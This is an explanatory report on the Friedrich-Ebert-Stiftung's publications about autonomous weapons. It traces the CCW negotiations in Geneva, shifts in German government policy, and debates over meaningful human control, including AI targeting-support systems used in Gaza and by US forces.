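# The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung on military AI and autonomous weapons

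## What is the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, and what has it published on autonomous weapons?

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) is a German political foundation close to the Social Democratic Party (SPD). It was founded in 1925 and named after Friedrich Ebert, the country's first democratically elected president. The Nazis banned it in 1933, and it started again in 1947, according to *Creating Social Justice* (2017), a short profile of its work in Israel. Today it offers political education in Germany, pays scholarships and works with partners in more than 100 countries. The foundation bases its values on social democracy and the trade union movement, and its archive keeps the minutes of the SPD's executive committee. It nonetheless describes itself on its *About us* page as working "autonomously and independently".

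The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung is funded almost entirely with public money. In its 2025 annual report, it put its income for 2024 at €200.3 million, of which €186.7 million came from four federal ministries. The development ministry gave the most, about €90 million, followed by the ministries for the interior (€49 million), foreign affairs (€26 million) and education and research (€21 million). The defence ministry was not one of the four. More than half of the foundation's spending went on international work. As of April 2026 it had 96 offices abroad, some of which handle relations with international organisations: New York and Geneva for the UN, Brussels for the EU, and Vienna for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

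The New York office issued three of the foundation's five papers on autonomous weapons. It connects FES offices around the world with the UN, and with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in Washington. It brings diplomats, UN officials, academics and campaigners together for workshops and conferences, and it publishes short policy papers. Its stated purpose is to bring the views of trade unions, women and developing countries into UN debates.

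### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The New York papers take their definition of autonomous weapons systems from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. *Laws for LAWS* (Minor, 2023) quotes a version in which these systems "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person still switches the weapon on or launches it, but does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike.

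A missile-defence system on a warship shows how this works. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, a radar scans the surrounding air and software compares the radar data with a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that represents an incoming missile. If an object fits the pattern, the system fires. The crew decided earlier that the system should shoot at whatever matches the profile within its range, but nobody on board chose that particular object or the moment of firing.

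A target profile can also be a heat shape or a weight. Minor gives the example of the anti-personnel landmine, which is triggered by weight. A farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier can, and this may happen years after it was laid. Civilians can also fall within the target profile of a missile defence system, though this problem is less severe, and armed forces try to limit the danger by restricting where and for how long they run the system. According to Minor, people generally have less control over such a weapon as the gap between their decision and the strike grows, the area gets larger or more complex, and the profile gets broader or harder to understand.

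The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and some weapons it covers, such as mines, have none. AI matters because it allows armed forces to use such weapons for longer, over wider areas and with more complicated target profiles, so an operator may no longer be able to foresee what will set one off.

Whether a weapon meets the definition also depends as much on how it is operated as on its hardware. The same missile-defence system is not acting autonomously if its crew has to confirm every shot. This makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether anyone has used an autonomous weapon. In 2023 Minor cited a UN expert panel's report that the Kargu-2, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it attacks, had been used in Libya. The Kargu-2 can recognise targets automatically, but this does not show that it chose a target by itself. In *Code and Conflict*, Minor (2025)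 judged from public information that, for now, humans still directly controlled target selection and firing in drones advertised as autonomous.

### How the talks in Geneva work

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from 1981. Its member states can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as Protocol V on unexploded munitions left behind after a war. They took up autonomous weapons in 2014, a year after a first discussion in the UN Human Rights Council, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the group's basic question as whether these weapons need new rules and, if so, whether the rules should be a political commitment or a binding protocol.

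The GGE met for ten days in 2025, five in March and five in September. Delegates went through a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and keeps updating. It covers the description of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), prohibitions and regulations, further measures to secure compliance, and accountability. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result would be legally binding.

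Decisions require consensus, so a single state can hold up a mandate to negotiate or keep a sentence out of a report. The main text agreed this way is a list of 11 non-binding Guiding Principles from 2019. They affirm that humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use. One warns against talking about the technology as if it were human. The principles do not mention human rights or use the phrase "meaningful human control", which refers to the demand that people understand, limit and answer for each use of force. In *Addressing the Threat of Autonomous Weapons*, Bolton, Byrne and colleagues (2021) regretted both omissions.

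States disagree even about the subject's name, which in Geneva is officially "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Bruun and colleagues report that most states would rather drop "lethal", because killing is an effect of using a weapon, not a fixed property of it, and because the word might leave out weapons that only injure people or damage objects. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, since it is in the group's title and mandate. The ICRC suggested keeping the word and adding a line to clarify that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded. This proposal had wide support, including, at first, from Israel and the United States.

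A second dispute concerns the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. They warn that leaving out identification could bring in guided missiles, which the group was never meant to address. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are among the many who answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The ICRC's older definition, from 2016, supports them, since the wording reproduced by Bolton and colleagues includes identifying in the meaning of "select". A narrower definition would mean that any future rules cover fewer weapons.

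### The papers, 2015 to 2025

The foundation's first publication on autonomous weapons was a study by the international lawyer Robin Geiss, released in June 2015, with an English edition in October. In *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Geiss (2015) argued that decisions affecting a person's life or physical integrity must not be handed to fully autonomous systems, and that Germany should work for a binding international ban on lethal ones. The foundation's journal on international politics, the IPG-Journal, published a notice of the study with the same recommendations.

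In November 2015 the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's Paris office published *Les nouvelles technologies militaires numériques et les systèmes d'armes autonomes*, a French edition of a paper by the foundation's working group on international security policy. The group's members came from the Bundestag (the German parliament), federal ministries and research institutes. The paper argues that leaving the decision to kill entirely to machines is unacceptable, and that Germany should push for international arms control before the technology is in service. It covers a wider range of subjects than the other papers, including cyberattacks, 3D-printed weapons and planning software that might one day advise governments in a crisis (the Pentagon was already looking at IBM's Watson). The working group does not reject military autonomy as such, and names rescue work and missile defence as areas where autonomous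 systems could protect lives.

Its definitions come largely from the Pentagon and distinguish more types of system than the ICRC's. An autonomous system selects and attacks targets without an operator needing to intervene or being able to. A supervised system lets the operator intervene and refuse an attack. A partly autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has chosen and approved beforehand. The warship's missile defence would be a supervised system, because a crew watches it and can stop it. The working group estimated that at least 30 countries already had more or less automated systems of that kind.

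The next paper came five years later from the New York office, which held three discussions in September and October 2020 under the title "New Alliances for Meaningful Human Control". The 13 participants included Niels Annen, then minister of state at the German Foreign Office, an arms-control official from the same ministry, a diplomat from Chile's mission in Geneva, a retired US Air Force general and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Bolton and five other participants then wrote *Addressing the Threat of Autonomous Weapons*, published in January 2021. *Addressing the Threat of Autonomous Weapons* calls for a binding instrument, preferably a new CCW protocol, that would oblige states to keep meaningful human control over each attack and prohibit weapons that do not allow it. The six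 wrote on their own behalf, not for the whole group. The wider group had disagreed about the meaning and value of the Guiding Principles, although a large majority thought that a good-faith reading required progress towards a binding agreement.

Elizabeth Minor, an adviser at the British non-profit organisation Article 36, wrote the next two papers, both for the New York office. *Laws for LAWS*, from February 2023, argues that many states already agree on banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others, and that those willing should therefore start writing law outside the CCW. In *Code and Conflict*, from May 2025, Minor argues that there is now enough common ground to open treaty negotiations, and that a treaty would reduce risks even if some states stayed out. The office timed the second paper to the UN General Assembly's informal consultations on autonomous weapons. Minor presented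 it alongside them on 13 May 2025, at a closed round table with Vivica Münkner, who worked on arms control at Germany's UN mission. The foundation also has an office in Geneva, where the CCW meets, but its recent papers on those talks come from New York.

In its annual report for 2025, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung says that arms control and the regulation of new technologies have clearly become more important. It wants people to see rearmament and arms control as parts of one responsible security policy, and to consider standards, transparency and verification from the start. The passage is general and does not mention autonomous weapons.

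### Whose views these are

The working group's paper and all three New York papers carry a notice that the views in them are not necessarily those of the foundation. The notice in the 2021 paper also covers the authors' employers. Publishers routinely print such notices, but these matter somewhat because most of the people who wrote the New York papers came from outside the foundation, and several had a declared stake in the outcome.

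Minor sits on the international and British steering groups of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Of the people who wrote the 2021 paper, only Volker Lehmann worked for the FES. Among his co-authors, Matilda Byrne coordinated the Australian campaign, Emilia Javorsky led advocacy on autonomous weapons at the Future of Life Institute, and Laura Nolan belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Matthew Breay Bolton, a political scientist at Pace University, had taken part in campaigns against landmines and killer robots. Ryan Gariepy co-founded Clearpath Robotics, which, according to his biography in the paper, was the first company to speak out publicly about the dangers of autonomous weapons.

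The New York papers largely make the campaign's own case, so they don't independently confirm it, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. Minor, for example, recommends that states examine a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and cites Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC as having already called for one.

The FES wanted these arguments heard, above all by diplomats, but that does not show that the SPD had adopted them as "social-democratic positions". The foundation chose the authors, paid for the work and went back to Minor for a second paper. The imprint of each New York paper also names the office's director as the person responsible. For the 2021 and 2023 papers that was Michael Bröning, who had belonged to the 2015 working group. That group was the closest to the party, with members from parliament and the ministries, and its concern for parliamentary control of military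 procurement is what one would expect from a party foundation. But its paper also carried the notice, and appeared as a contribution to a debate that its authors thought Germany had hardly begun.

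## Why did the 2015 papers call for a ban, and did German governments follow?

Robin Geiss and the foundation's working group both argued in 2015 that a person must make the decision to kill. Geiss wanted Germany to seek a binding ban, outside the CCW if necessary, while the working group wanted arms control that Germany could agree with its allies. Coalition agreements from 2013, 2018 and 2021 all promised to work to outlaw some autonomous weapons, but in practice German governments stayed much closer to the working group's position than to Geiss's.

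### Geiss's "critical decisions"

Geiss called decisions "critical" if they affect important legal interests, above all life and physical integrity. The study's summary gives legal and ethical reasons for not delegating such decisions to completely autonomous systems. Besides the ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons, Geiss wanted Germany to push for as much human control as possible over every critical decision.

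The demand for human control is broader than the ban because physical integrity is on the list. A robot that fires rubber bullets at a crowd might not count as a lethal weapon, but each shot would still involve a critical decision.

Whether existing law already forbids such weapons is a separate question, and Geiss's later work treats it as unsettled. In a 2017 chapter, he and Henning Lahmann found the law unclear on how states must test these weapons, how human dignity bears on the interaction between people and machines, and what meaningful human control requires, according to the University of Glasgow's *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). Two years later Geiss went further, asking in the abstract of a talk whether the rules of humanitarian law are even the right ones once machines take part in fighting. The abstract is printed in HIIG's *ReferentInnen*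 (2019), a Berlin research institute's list of speakers. These doubts help explain the call for a treaty, since a treaty would mostly repeat existing law if that law already clearly prohibited the weapons.

### The working group's case

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's working group cited Geiss's conclusion and put more weight on responsibility. It argued that human dignity means treating people as responsible for what they do, so a person must deliberately start any use of military force and have the consequences on their conscience, and having programmed the machine is not enough. The objection applies most clearly to what the group called autonomous systems, and less to supervised or partly autonomous ones.

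The group used the chain of command as an example. Normally an officer gives an order to a soldier, and both can be held responsible for what happens. With an autonomous weapon, the officer would instruct a uniformed IT specialist, who would load a mission into the weapon's software. The group asked who would be responsible if a malfunction killed bystanders, and left the question open.

Some lawyers think autonomous weapons leave no gap in responsibility, because a commander is responsible for the lawful use of any weapon. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, reply that this makes sense only if the commander could foresee what the weapon would do. That seems right, but it also narrows the working group's argument, because a predictable autonomous weapon in a small, empty stretch of sea would leave no gap.

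In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Dahlmann and Dickow argue that autonomous weapons violate human dignity because a machine doesn't understand what it means to kill someone, so the person it targets becomes a mere data point. No technical improvement would change this. Someone who looks only at results would still accept the weapons if they saved enough lives. But a cruise missile understands nothing either, so what matters is whether a person has thought about the killing, and the dispute is about how specific that thought has to be. Is it enough for a commander to know that a drone will attack soldiers somewhere in a valley, or must someone consider each soldier? The working group's answer, a voluntary act for which a human is responsible, could fit either standard.

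Its other main worry was that governments would find it easier to intervene, and to justify intervening to the public, if autonomous weapons reduced the danger to their soldiers and the cost of an intervention. Dahlmann and Dickow found no published empirical studies of whether unmanned weapons lower the military threshold for using force, but they found theoretical support in work by Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig on why such weapons appeal to democracies, and a real case in the CIA's targeted killings by drone. The case suggests that the working group was right that lower risk and cost make it easier to use force. But people controlled those drones remotely, so it also suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of this effect in place.

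### Arms control that allies could accept

The working group wanted early action because, in its account, politicians had only ever noticed the effects of new technology afterwards, as with nuclear physics and the internet. It proposed agreements on the greatest possible transparency, a code of conduct, confidence-building measures and verification. At home, it wanted members of parliament to acquire enough technical knowledge to control military procurement properly. (It had similar concerns about command and planning software.)

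Verification is probably the weakest part of this programme. Dahlmann and Dickow point out that many components come from the civilian market and that a software update can make an existing weapon more autonomous. Inspectors counting launchers could miss such an update.

The group's programme was also milder than Geiss's, as it sought an agreement within the EU and NATO to permanently protect human decision-making, not a treaty ban. Germany's forces had to remain able to operate with those of its allies, and the group warned that uncoordinated national rules could damage the alliance's cohesion. This condition gave a lot of influence to allies that did not want a ban. The United States was already developing autonomous weapons under what the group called "adequate human control", and the group admitted that it was hard to know what that meant.

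The group's exception for air and missile defence is easier to justify for missiles than for aircraft. People react too slowly to stop some incoming weapons, and shooting down a missile kills nobody on board. But an aircraft may have a crew, and the group did not explain why its argument from dignity would not protect that crew.

### Did the Geiss study shape German policy?

The University of Glasgow, where Geiss was a professor, makes the largest claim for the study's influence. In a case study for the Research Excellence Framework, it wrote that his research had been "instrumental in shaping national policy", and named the FES study as the most notable part of that research. The Framework is a national assessment that affects British universities' public funding, so Glasgow had a good reason to present the influence as strongly as it could.

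The case study's evidence consists mainly of two letters and the 2018 coalition agreement. One letter is from a former deputy head of arms control at the German Foreign Office, who confirms that Geiss "contributed to informing government policy" on aspects of a regulatory framework mentioned in the agreement. This is a much weaker claim than "instrumental". The other letter is from the head of the FES's international policy analysis division. The case study lists it as confirmation of Geiss's influence but doesn't quote it, and the FES was vouching for a study it had published.

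The timing makes it even harder to argue that the government followed the study, because the CDU/CSU and the SPD had already promised something very similar in their coalition agreement two years earlier, in 2013. *Ulrich Freys Kritik zum Koalitionsvertrag Union* quotes the passage, which came out of a dispute over buying combat drones. The parties agreed to work to outlaw, under international law, fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people.

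The same parties governed again from 2018. Their new coalition agreement contains the line that Glasgow cites, which Rubner (2020), in *Diplomats vs. Robots*, translates as "We reject autonomous weapon systems that are beyond the control of humans." A second sentence says they want to "condemn them worldwide". The term "autonomous" is new, but the pledge no longer refers explicitly to international law. Neither sentence mentions human dignity or critical decisions. Whether or not the study influenced this passage, it is no more binding than the earlier pledge.

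These ideas could have reached Berlin through the debate in Geneva as well as through Geiss. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, the organisation that Elizabeth Minor advises, and was already in use in Geneva, where German diplomats heard it for years.

The case study is more convincing about Geiss's access to officials. The Foreign Office invited Geiss to speak at a CCW meeting in April 2016, then had Geiss edit a volume of statements from the meeting, which went to all 124 member states. The best-supported example is from Norway, where a committee reviewing the ethical guidelines of the state pension fund asked for a briefing in 2019. The fund then ruled out investment in certain autonomous weapons, and a member of its ethics council wrote a letter crediting Geiss's research and briefing with much of the definition. The letter links a specific text to specific advice.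 For Germany, the evidence suggests that Geiss helped diplomats argue for something the government had already promised.

The working group had less visible influence. It wanted the debate over the government's next defence white paper to cover military autonomy, but the 2016 white paper did not mention military robotics, according to Dahlmann and Dickow. The full Bundestag did not deal with autonomous weapons until late 2018.

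### What Germany promised and what it did

The coalition agreements use the German word *Ächtung*, which can mean either condemning something or outlawing it. Dahlmann and colleagues noted in 2021 that the government's wording did not necessarily mean a legally binding ban.

Heiko Maas, the SPD politician who was foreign minister from 2018 to 2021, called for a ban several times. Dahlmann and Dickow report that he also made clear Germany would go step by step, starting with a political declaration and keeping a binding ban as the long-term goal. Germany and France had proposed such a declaration in 2017. Germany saw it as a first step, but France had shown no openness to following it with anything binding. Germany was not among the 28 states that had called for a ban by then.

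Rubner defends this approach because states agree to non-binding rules more readily, a later treaty can build on them, and some may eventually become customary law. Rubner also points to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 110 states had joined by 2020, but not the main countries that make and use the weapons. This is a reasonable case for starting with a declaration, but so far the softer approach has produced little in Geneva beyond the 11 Guiding Principles of 2019, and the large military powers have given up nothing in return.

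In the Bundestag, two opposition parties, the Greens and the Left Party, called for the ban that Geiss had recommended in a study for the SPD's own foundation. Both wanted a binding ban, agreed outside the CCW if necessary, with whichever states were willing. In 2020 the Bundestag, where the governing CDU/CSU and SPD had a majority, rejected three of their motions. According to Dahlmann and colleagues, several parliamentary groups objected that there was no agreed definition and did not want to restrict the technology too early.

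Something similar happened with EU funding. In January 2019 the Bundestag rejected a Green proposal that Germany should work to exclude autonomous weapons from the European Defence Fund. By March, EU negotiators had agreed to exclude them anyway, at the European Parliament's request. The fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control. This rule is binding, but it covers development funding, not the weapons' use.

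### A narrow definition of the weapons to be banned

The strength of Germany's promise also depends on which weapons it covers. In a 2018 reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Bundestag, the government said that its answers concerned only conceivable future weapons wholly removed from human decisions over life and death. The 2021 coalition agreement between the SPD, the Greens and the Free Democrats used similar terms, promising to promote the outlawing of lethal autonomous weapons "completely beyond the control of humans", in the translation by Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

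That year France also proposed, with Germany's support, a definition under which a fully autonomous lethal weapon selects its target and starts an attack without human intervention, and can also modify its strategic mission. France and Germany wanted to prohibit such weapons completely, but only to regulate partially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets within limits that people have set.

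The working group had used nearly the same words as the Franco-German definition, but with different meanings. A drone that circles over an area marked by an operator and picks its own targets there, with nobody able to stop it, is autonomous by the group's definition but only partially autonomous by the Franco-German one, because it can't change its mission. It would therefore escape the ban, though regulation might still forbid many uses of it. Germany wanted to prohibit outright weapons that can rewrite their own missions, which armed forces have little reason to want because a commander gains nothing from them.

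In 2022 Germany joined Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing a version of the two-tier approach. According to Minor, their working paper would recognise a prohibition on weapons that do not comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest to ensure that they do. A machine that could distinguish soldiers from civilians as reliably as a person might pass this legal test, but Geiss would still have objected on ethical grounds to leaving the decision to it.

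### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 weakened the case for Germany's approach in Geneva, which was to accept a political declaration because it might bring in the major military powers. Russia boycotted the March meeting of the GGE, and no text could pass without its consent. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues expected the states to declare the group a failure after its next meeting in July, but it was still meeting in 2025. Agreement with Russia, however, had become much less likely.

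The invasion also gave Germany stronger military reasons to keep its options open. Three days after it began, Chancellor Olaf Scholz, of the SPD, promised to spend more than two per cent of GDP on defence every year and announced a €100 billion special fund for the armed forces. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues expected the money to speed up existing projects, including the Future Combat Air System, a network of aircraft and other systems planned with France and Spain, parts of which would have autonomous functions. An expert panel was supposed to keep the project consistent with the promise to outlaw weapons outside human control.

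Advice to the government changed as well. In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow, at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, called a global ban on weapons without human control an ethical and legal imperative. Three years later, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, writing for the same institute, still wanted Germany to keep its promise, but they also wanted its national position to acknowledge the military benefits of autonomy, such as speed, precision and the protection of soldiers. Germany had no such position at the time, possibly because the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry disagreed.

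The SPD's role had changed too. Its ministers ran the Foreign Office, which leads the German delegation to the GGE, until December 2021 and have since run the Defence Ministry, which has to equip the armed forces. The SPD's *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025), its agreement with the CDU and CSU, keeps defence with the SPD and gives the Foreign Office to the CDU. The CDU and CSU also appoint all the ministers of state at the Foreign Office, a post Niels Annen of the SPD held when he joined the foundation's discussions in 2020.

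The agreement supports a European defence union within NATO and closer cooperation on planning, developing and buying weapons. More of Germany's weapons would then be shared projects, which makes the working group's old concern about operating with allies more pressing. These arrangements do not determine what Germany argues for in Geneva, but they limit what the SPD can do alone. The coalition's parliamentary groups must vote together, even on matters the agreement does not cover, so the SPD could vote for another opposition proposal for a treaty ban only with the consent of the CDU and CSU.

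## What would human control require, and does it cover software that only suggests targets?

German governments promised to reject weapons beyond human control without explaining what that control would involve. The foundation's New York office took up the question in September 2020 with the project "New Alliances for Meaningful Human Control". According to the project page, the office wanted to build a coalition of UN member states, researchers, campaigners and companies that would turn the 11 Guiding Principles of 2019 into stronger international rules. The project's name originally included "Curb Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", but the participants changed it during the first discussions because they were interested in the idea of human control.

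The chair's summary of those discussions, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Moving Beyond the 11 Guiding Principles to a Multilateral Instrument* (2020), records a dispute over the Guiding Principles, though nobody in the group thought they were enough. Several participants worried that the talks concentrated too much on humanitarian law and neglected human rights law and trade controls on civilian technology that could be turned into weapons. The participants all agreed that policymakers who opposed only self-aware "Terminator" robots were drawing attention away from real weapons. The Franco-German definition has a similar effect, even though two German officials were in the group.

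The summary contains none of the technical requirements that made the resulting paper distinctive. They first appeared in the 2021 paper by Bolton and colleagues, and there is no sign that the diplomats in the group accepted them.

### Why the Guiding Principles were not enough

Three of the principles deal with the human role. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. "Human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use is lawful, but it may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. Armed forces should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command.

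Bolton and colleagues objected that such vague phrases would hardly restrain anyone unless states defined them. A government could point to engineers who tested a drone years before the attack and call that human-machine interaction. It could also name a commander who would answer for the attack, even if the commander could not see or stop it.

Most of the other principles require less. For example, states should check whether a new weapon is lawful and consider the risk that hackers or terrorists might get hold of it. The majority in the FES discussions read the principles as a commitment to work towards a treaty. That reading was therefore generous, especially since states had affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

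### What the 2021 paper would require

Bolton and colleagues wanted a duty specific enough to check. An operator would have to take an active part in each attack, which engineers call being "in the loop", and keep control from the weapon's activation until the attack ends or someone aborts it. The operator would need real-time information about what the weapon is doing, sent over a reliable communications link, as well as enough time to make a real decision about the target and a way to intervene and switch the weapon off. They add that a minimum of one operator per weapon "may help".

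If software suggests the targets, operators must also learn what it can and cannot do and how it is known to fail. This is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and ignore contradictory information. Bolton and colleagues also wanted designers and commanders to counter this bias through the system's design and the procedures around it, but they cited no evidence on how well any of these measures work.

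Point-defence weapons, such as anti-missile guns, could still fire by themselves in automatic mode, provided a responsible person watches them continuously and can interrupt them. They must also have a routine mode in which they cannot fire until a person confirms.

These rules come close to banning autonomous weapons. If an operator takes an active part in every attack, the weapon hardly fits the Red Cross definition of an autonomous one. The rules leave a little room, because a single attack might include several strikes, for example on a column of tanks. But outside point defence, the 2021 paper leaves few situations in which a weapon could lawfully choose its own targets.

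### The legal models

Bolton and colleagues proposed a duty to maintain and ensure human control over individual attacks, in peace as well as war. Its main model is Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. The Red Cross interprets this to mean that a state must not help anyone violate humanitarian law and must do what it reasonably can to prevent and stop violations, including by its allies. Under the proposed duty, a government could have to ask how an ally supervises its drones before supplying more of them.

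The second model is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a violent attack obviously would. Bolton and colleagues suggested borrowing this wording but did not claim that the regulation applies to armies. The word "solely" is a problem because an army could argue that a decision was no longer solely automated once an officer had approved it, even after only a brief look.

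For cases where control fails anyway, they looked to the CCW's Protocol V on unexploded munitions, which provides for help to victims. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise require states to pursue an effective remedy, including help for the people harmed.

### Twenty drones and a ship's gun

Suppose one operator launches twenty loitering munitions over a valley. Each circles until its camera detects something that matches the profile of an armoured vehicle, then dives at it. If each munition finds a possible target every five minutes, the operator faces a new one every 15 seconds on average, while also having to follow the other nineteen munitions. This arrangement fails the 2021 test. Making the munitions wait for confirmation would put the operator back in the loop but wouldn't give them more time to think. A single munition with its own operator, a working video link and an abort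 button would pass if the operator had time to assess the target.

A ship's anti-missile gun meets the requirement for human control as long as it normally waits for human confirmation before firing and an officer stays at the console to watch it whenever it is in automatic mode.

Supervision may offer less protection here than it seems to. Ships need such guns because people react too slowly, so a supervisor will often be too slow to stop a mistaken first shot and may only prevent the second. The safety of an airliner that strays into range depends mostly on what the ship's crew decided earlier about when and where to use automatic mode.

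### The military objection and looser controls

The same problem affects many other weapons. Armed forces want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam a drone's communications link. Under the 2021 rules, every drone that lost its link would have to break off its attack, so an army that followed the rules could lose its drones to jamming while its enemy's kept flying. Swarms are attractive because one person can direct many machines, which a minimum of one operator per weapon would rule out. Metis' *The security-policy effects of digitisation*, a study from the Bundeswehr University, predicted that autonomy would multiply an army's strength and make its operations faster and more precise, but also warned of legal, ethical and escalation risks.

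The United States has a more general objection. According to a 2022 paper by Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues for SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, American officials take "human control" to mean direct manual intervention and would rather control the weapon's effects.

One reply is that mistakes are also most likely in these situations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that automation bias is worst, and a human safeguard missing, exactly where autonomy is most useful to the military. Developers train targeting software on examples from particular places, and in a different environment it may give wrong answers with great confidence. A drone that has lost its link may be in such an environment, with nobody able to correct it. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an army under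 attack would be better off without the drone.

Minor's two papers for the foundation offer a way around part of this dispute. The controls they discuss don't require a constant link to the weapon and mostly apply before launch. Commanders limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of the operation, and users must understand how the system works and what it is likely to do where it is used. In Minor's 2025 account, control depends on the user's lawful intentions effectively limiting the weapon's effects.

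The twenty munitions could pass this test if the operator restricted them to attacking armoured vehicles for half an hour in a valley that civilians had left. They would fail if the operator did not know that the software sometimes mistook tractors for tanks. If their target profile included people, they would come under the separate ban that Minor wants states to consider.

Minor's controls are easier for armies to accept. In 2022 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom listed very similar measures as good practice, while rejecting a treaty. Most states in Geneva now support the flexible phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues report that in August 2025 Germany and ten other European states argued that the human involvement required by law depends on the context. This flexibility makes the human decision much less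 specific. The operator in the valley decides to destroy armoured vehicles in general, and no person considers the particular vehicle before the munition hits it.

### When the software only suggests

A decision-support system leaves the final choice to a person. In 2015 the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's working group doubted that this would be enough for human control. It expected computers to simulate crises, predict how the other side would behave and propose responses. Politicians and officers might then believe they were deciding freely while they only chose among options a computer had prepared, and after years of good advice they might no longer notice. The group also asked what would happen if both sides in a crisis relied on such programs, and whether leaders could still act if the computers failed.

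The group considered this more serious than autonomy in battlefield weapons because it affects political control over the armed forces as a whole, but admitted that there were no scientific studies of the subject yet. It was thinking mainly of governments and general staffs, whereas the best-known reports since then concern intelligence officers who approve individual targets.

Minor argued in 2025 that the systems Israel used in Gaza proposed targets so quickly that there was very little chance of a deliberate, or even lawful, decision about each one. In Minor's view, strikes that follow nominal approval of such a list are "not that different" from strikes by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control.

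Minor's main source on the targeting of people is an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It describes Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. In the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), an anonymous source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Fortune (2024), the article also claimed that Israel had previously reserved such assassinations for senior Hamas operatives whom it had thoroughly assessed. UPI (2024) reported that the Guardian, which had access to the same accounts, put the number of suspected targets at 37,000.

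At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those names would be mistakes. Checking that each target was male would miss most of them, because a man the software had wrongly marked would pass. According to The Conversation, an intelligence officer told Middle East Eye in 2023 that human review of every target was "not feasible at all".

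Israel rejects this account. In its response to the Guardian, the Israeli army said that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reproduces the passage in which the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the army as saying that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", who must check independently that each target is lawful.

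Both accounts could be partly true. The army describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, says outsiders can't settle the matter without full access to the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Those flaws make quick approval more dangerous, though they don't show how quickly officers approved targets.

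If the 20-second figure is right for a large share of strikes, Minor's comparison seems fair, because an officer who has no time to examine the evidence can't correct the software's mistakes. But an army can slow down a decision-support system by assigning more analysts or approving fewer targets, while it can't restore control over a drone whose link the enemy has jammed.

### Evidence from American operations

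The United States has used similar software for longer than the public knew. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, trains algorithms to detect people and vehicles in drone footage and other images. Its Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, combines these detections with other data on a single screen.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, Barakat, the people inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Detecting the vehicle did not show who was in it. The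 duty to assist victims that Bolton and colleagues proposed might have helped Barakat, but only if it also covered attacks that a person had approved.

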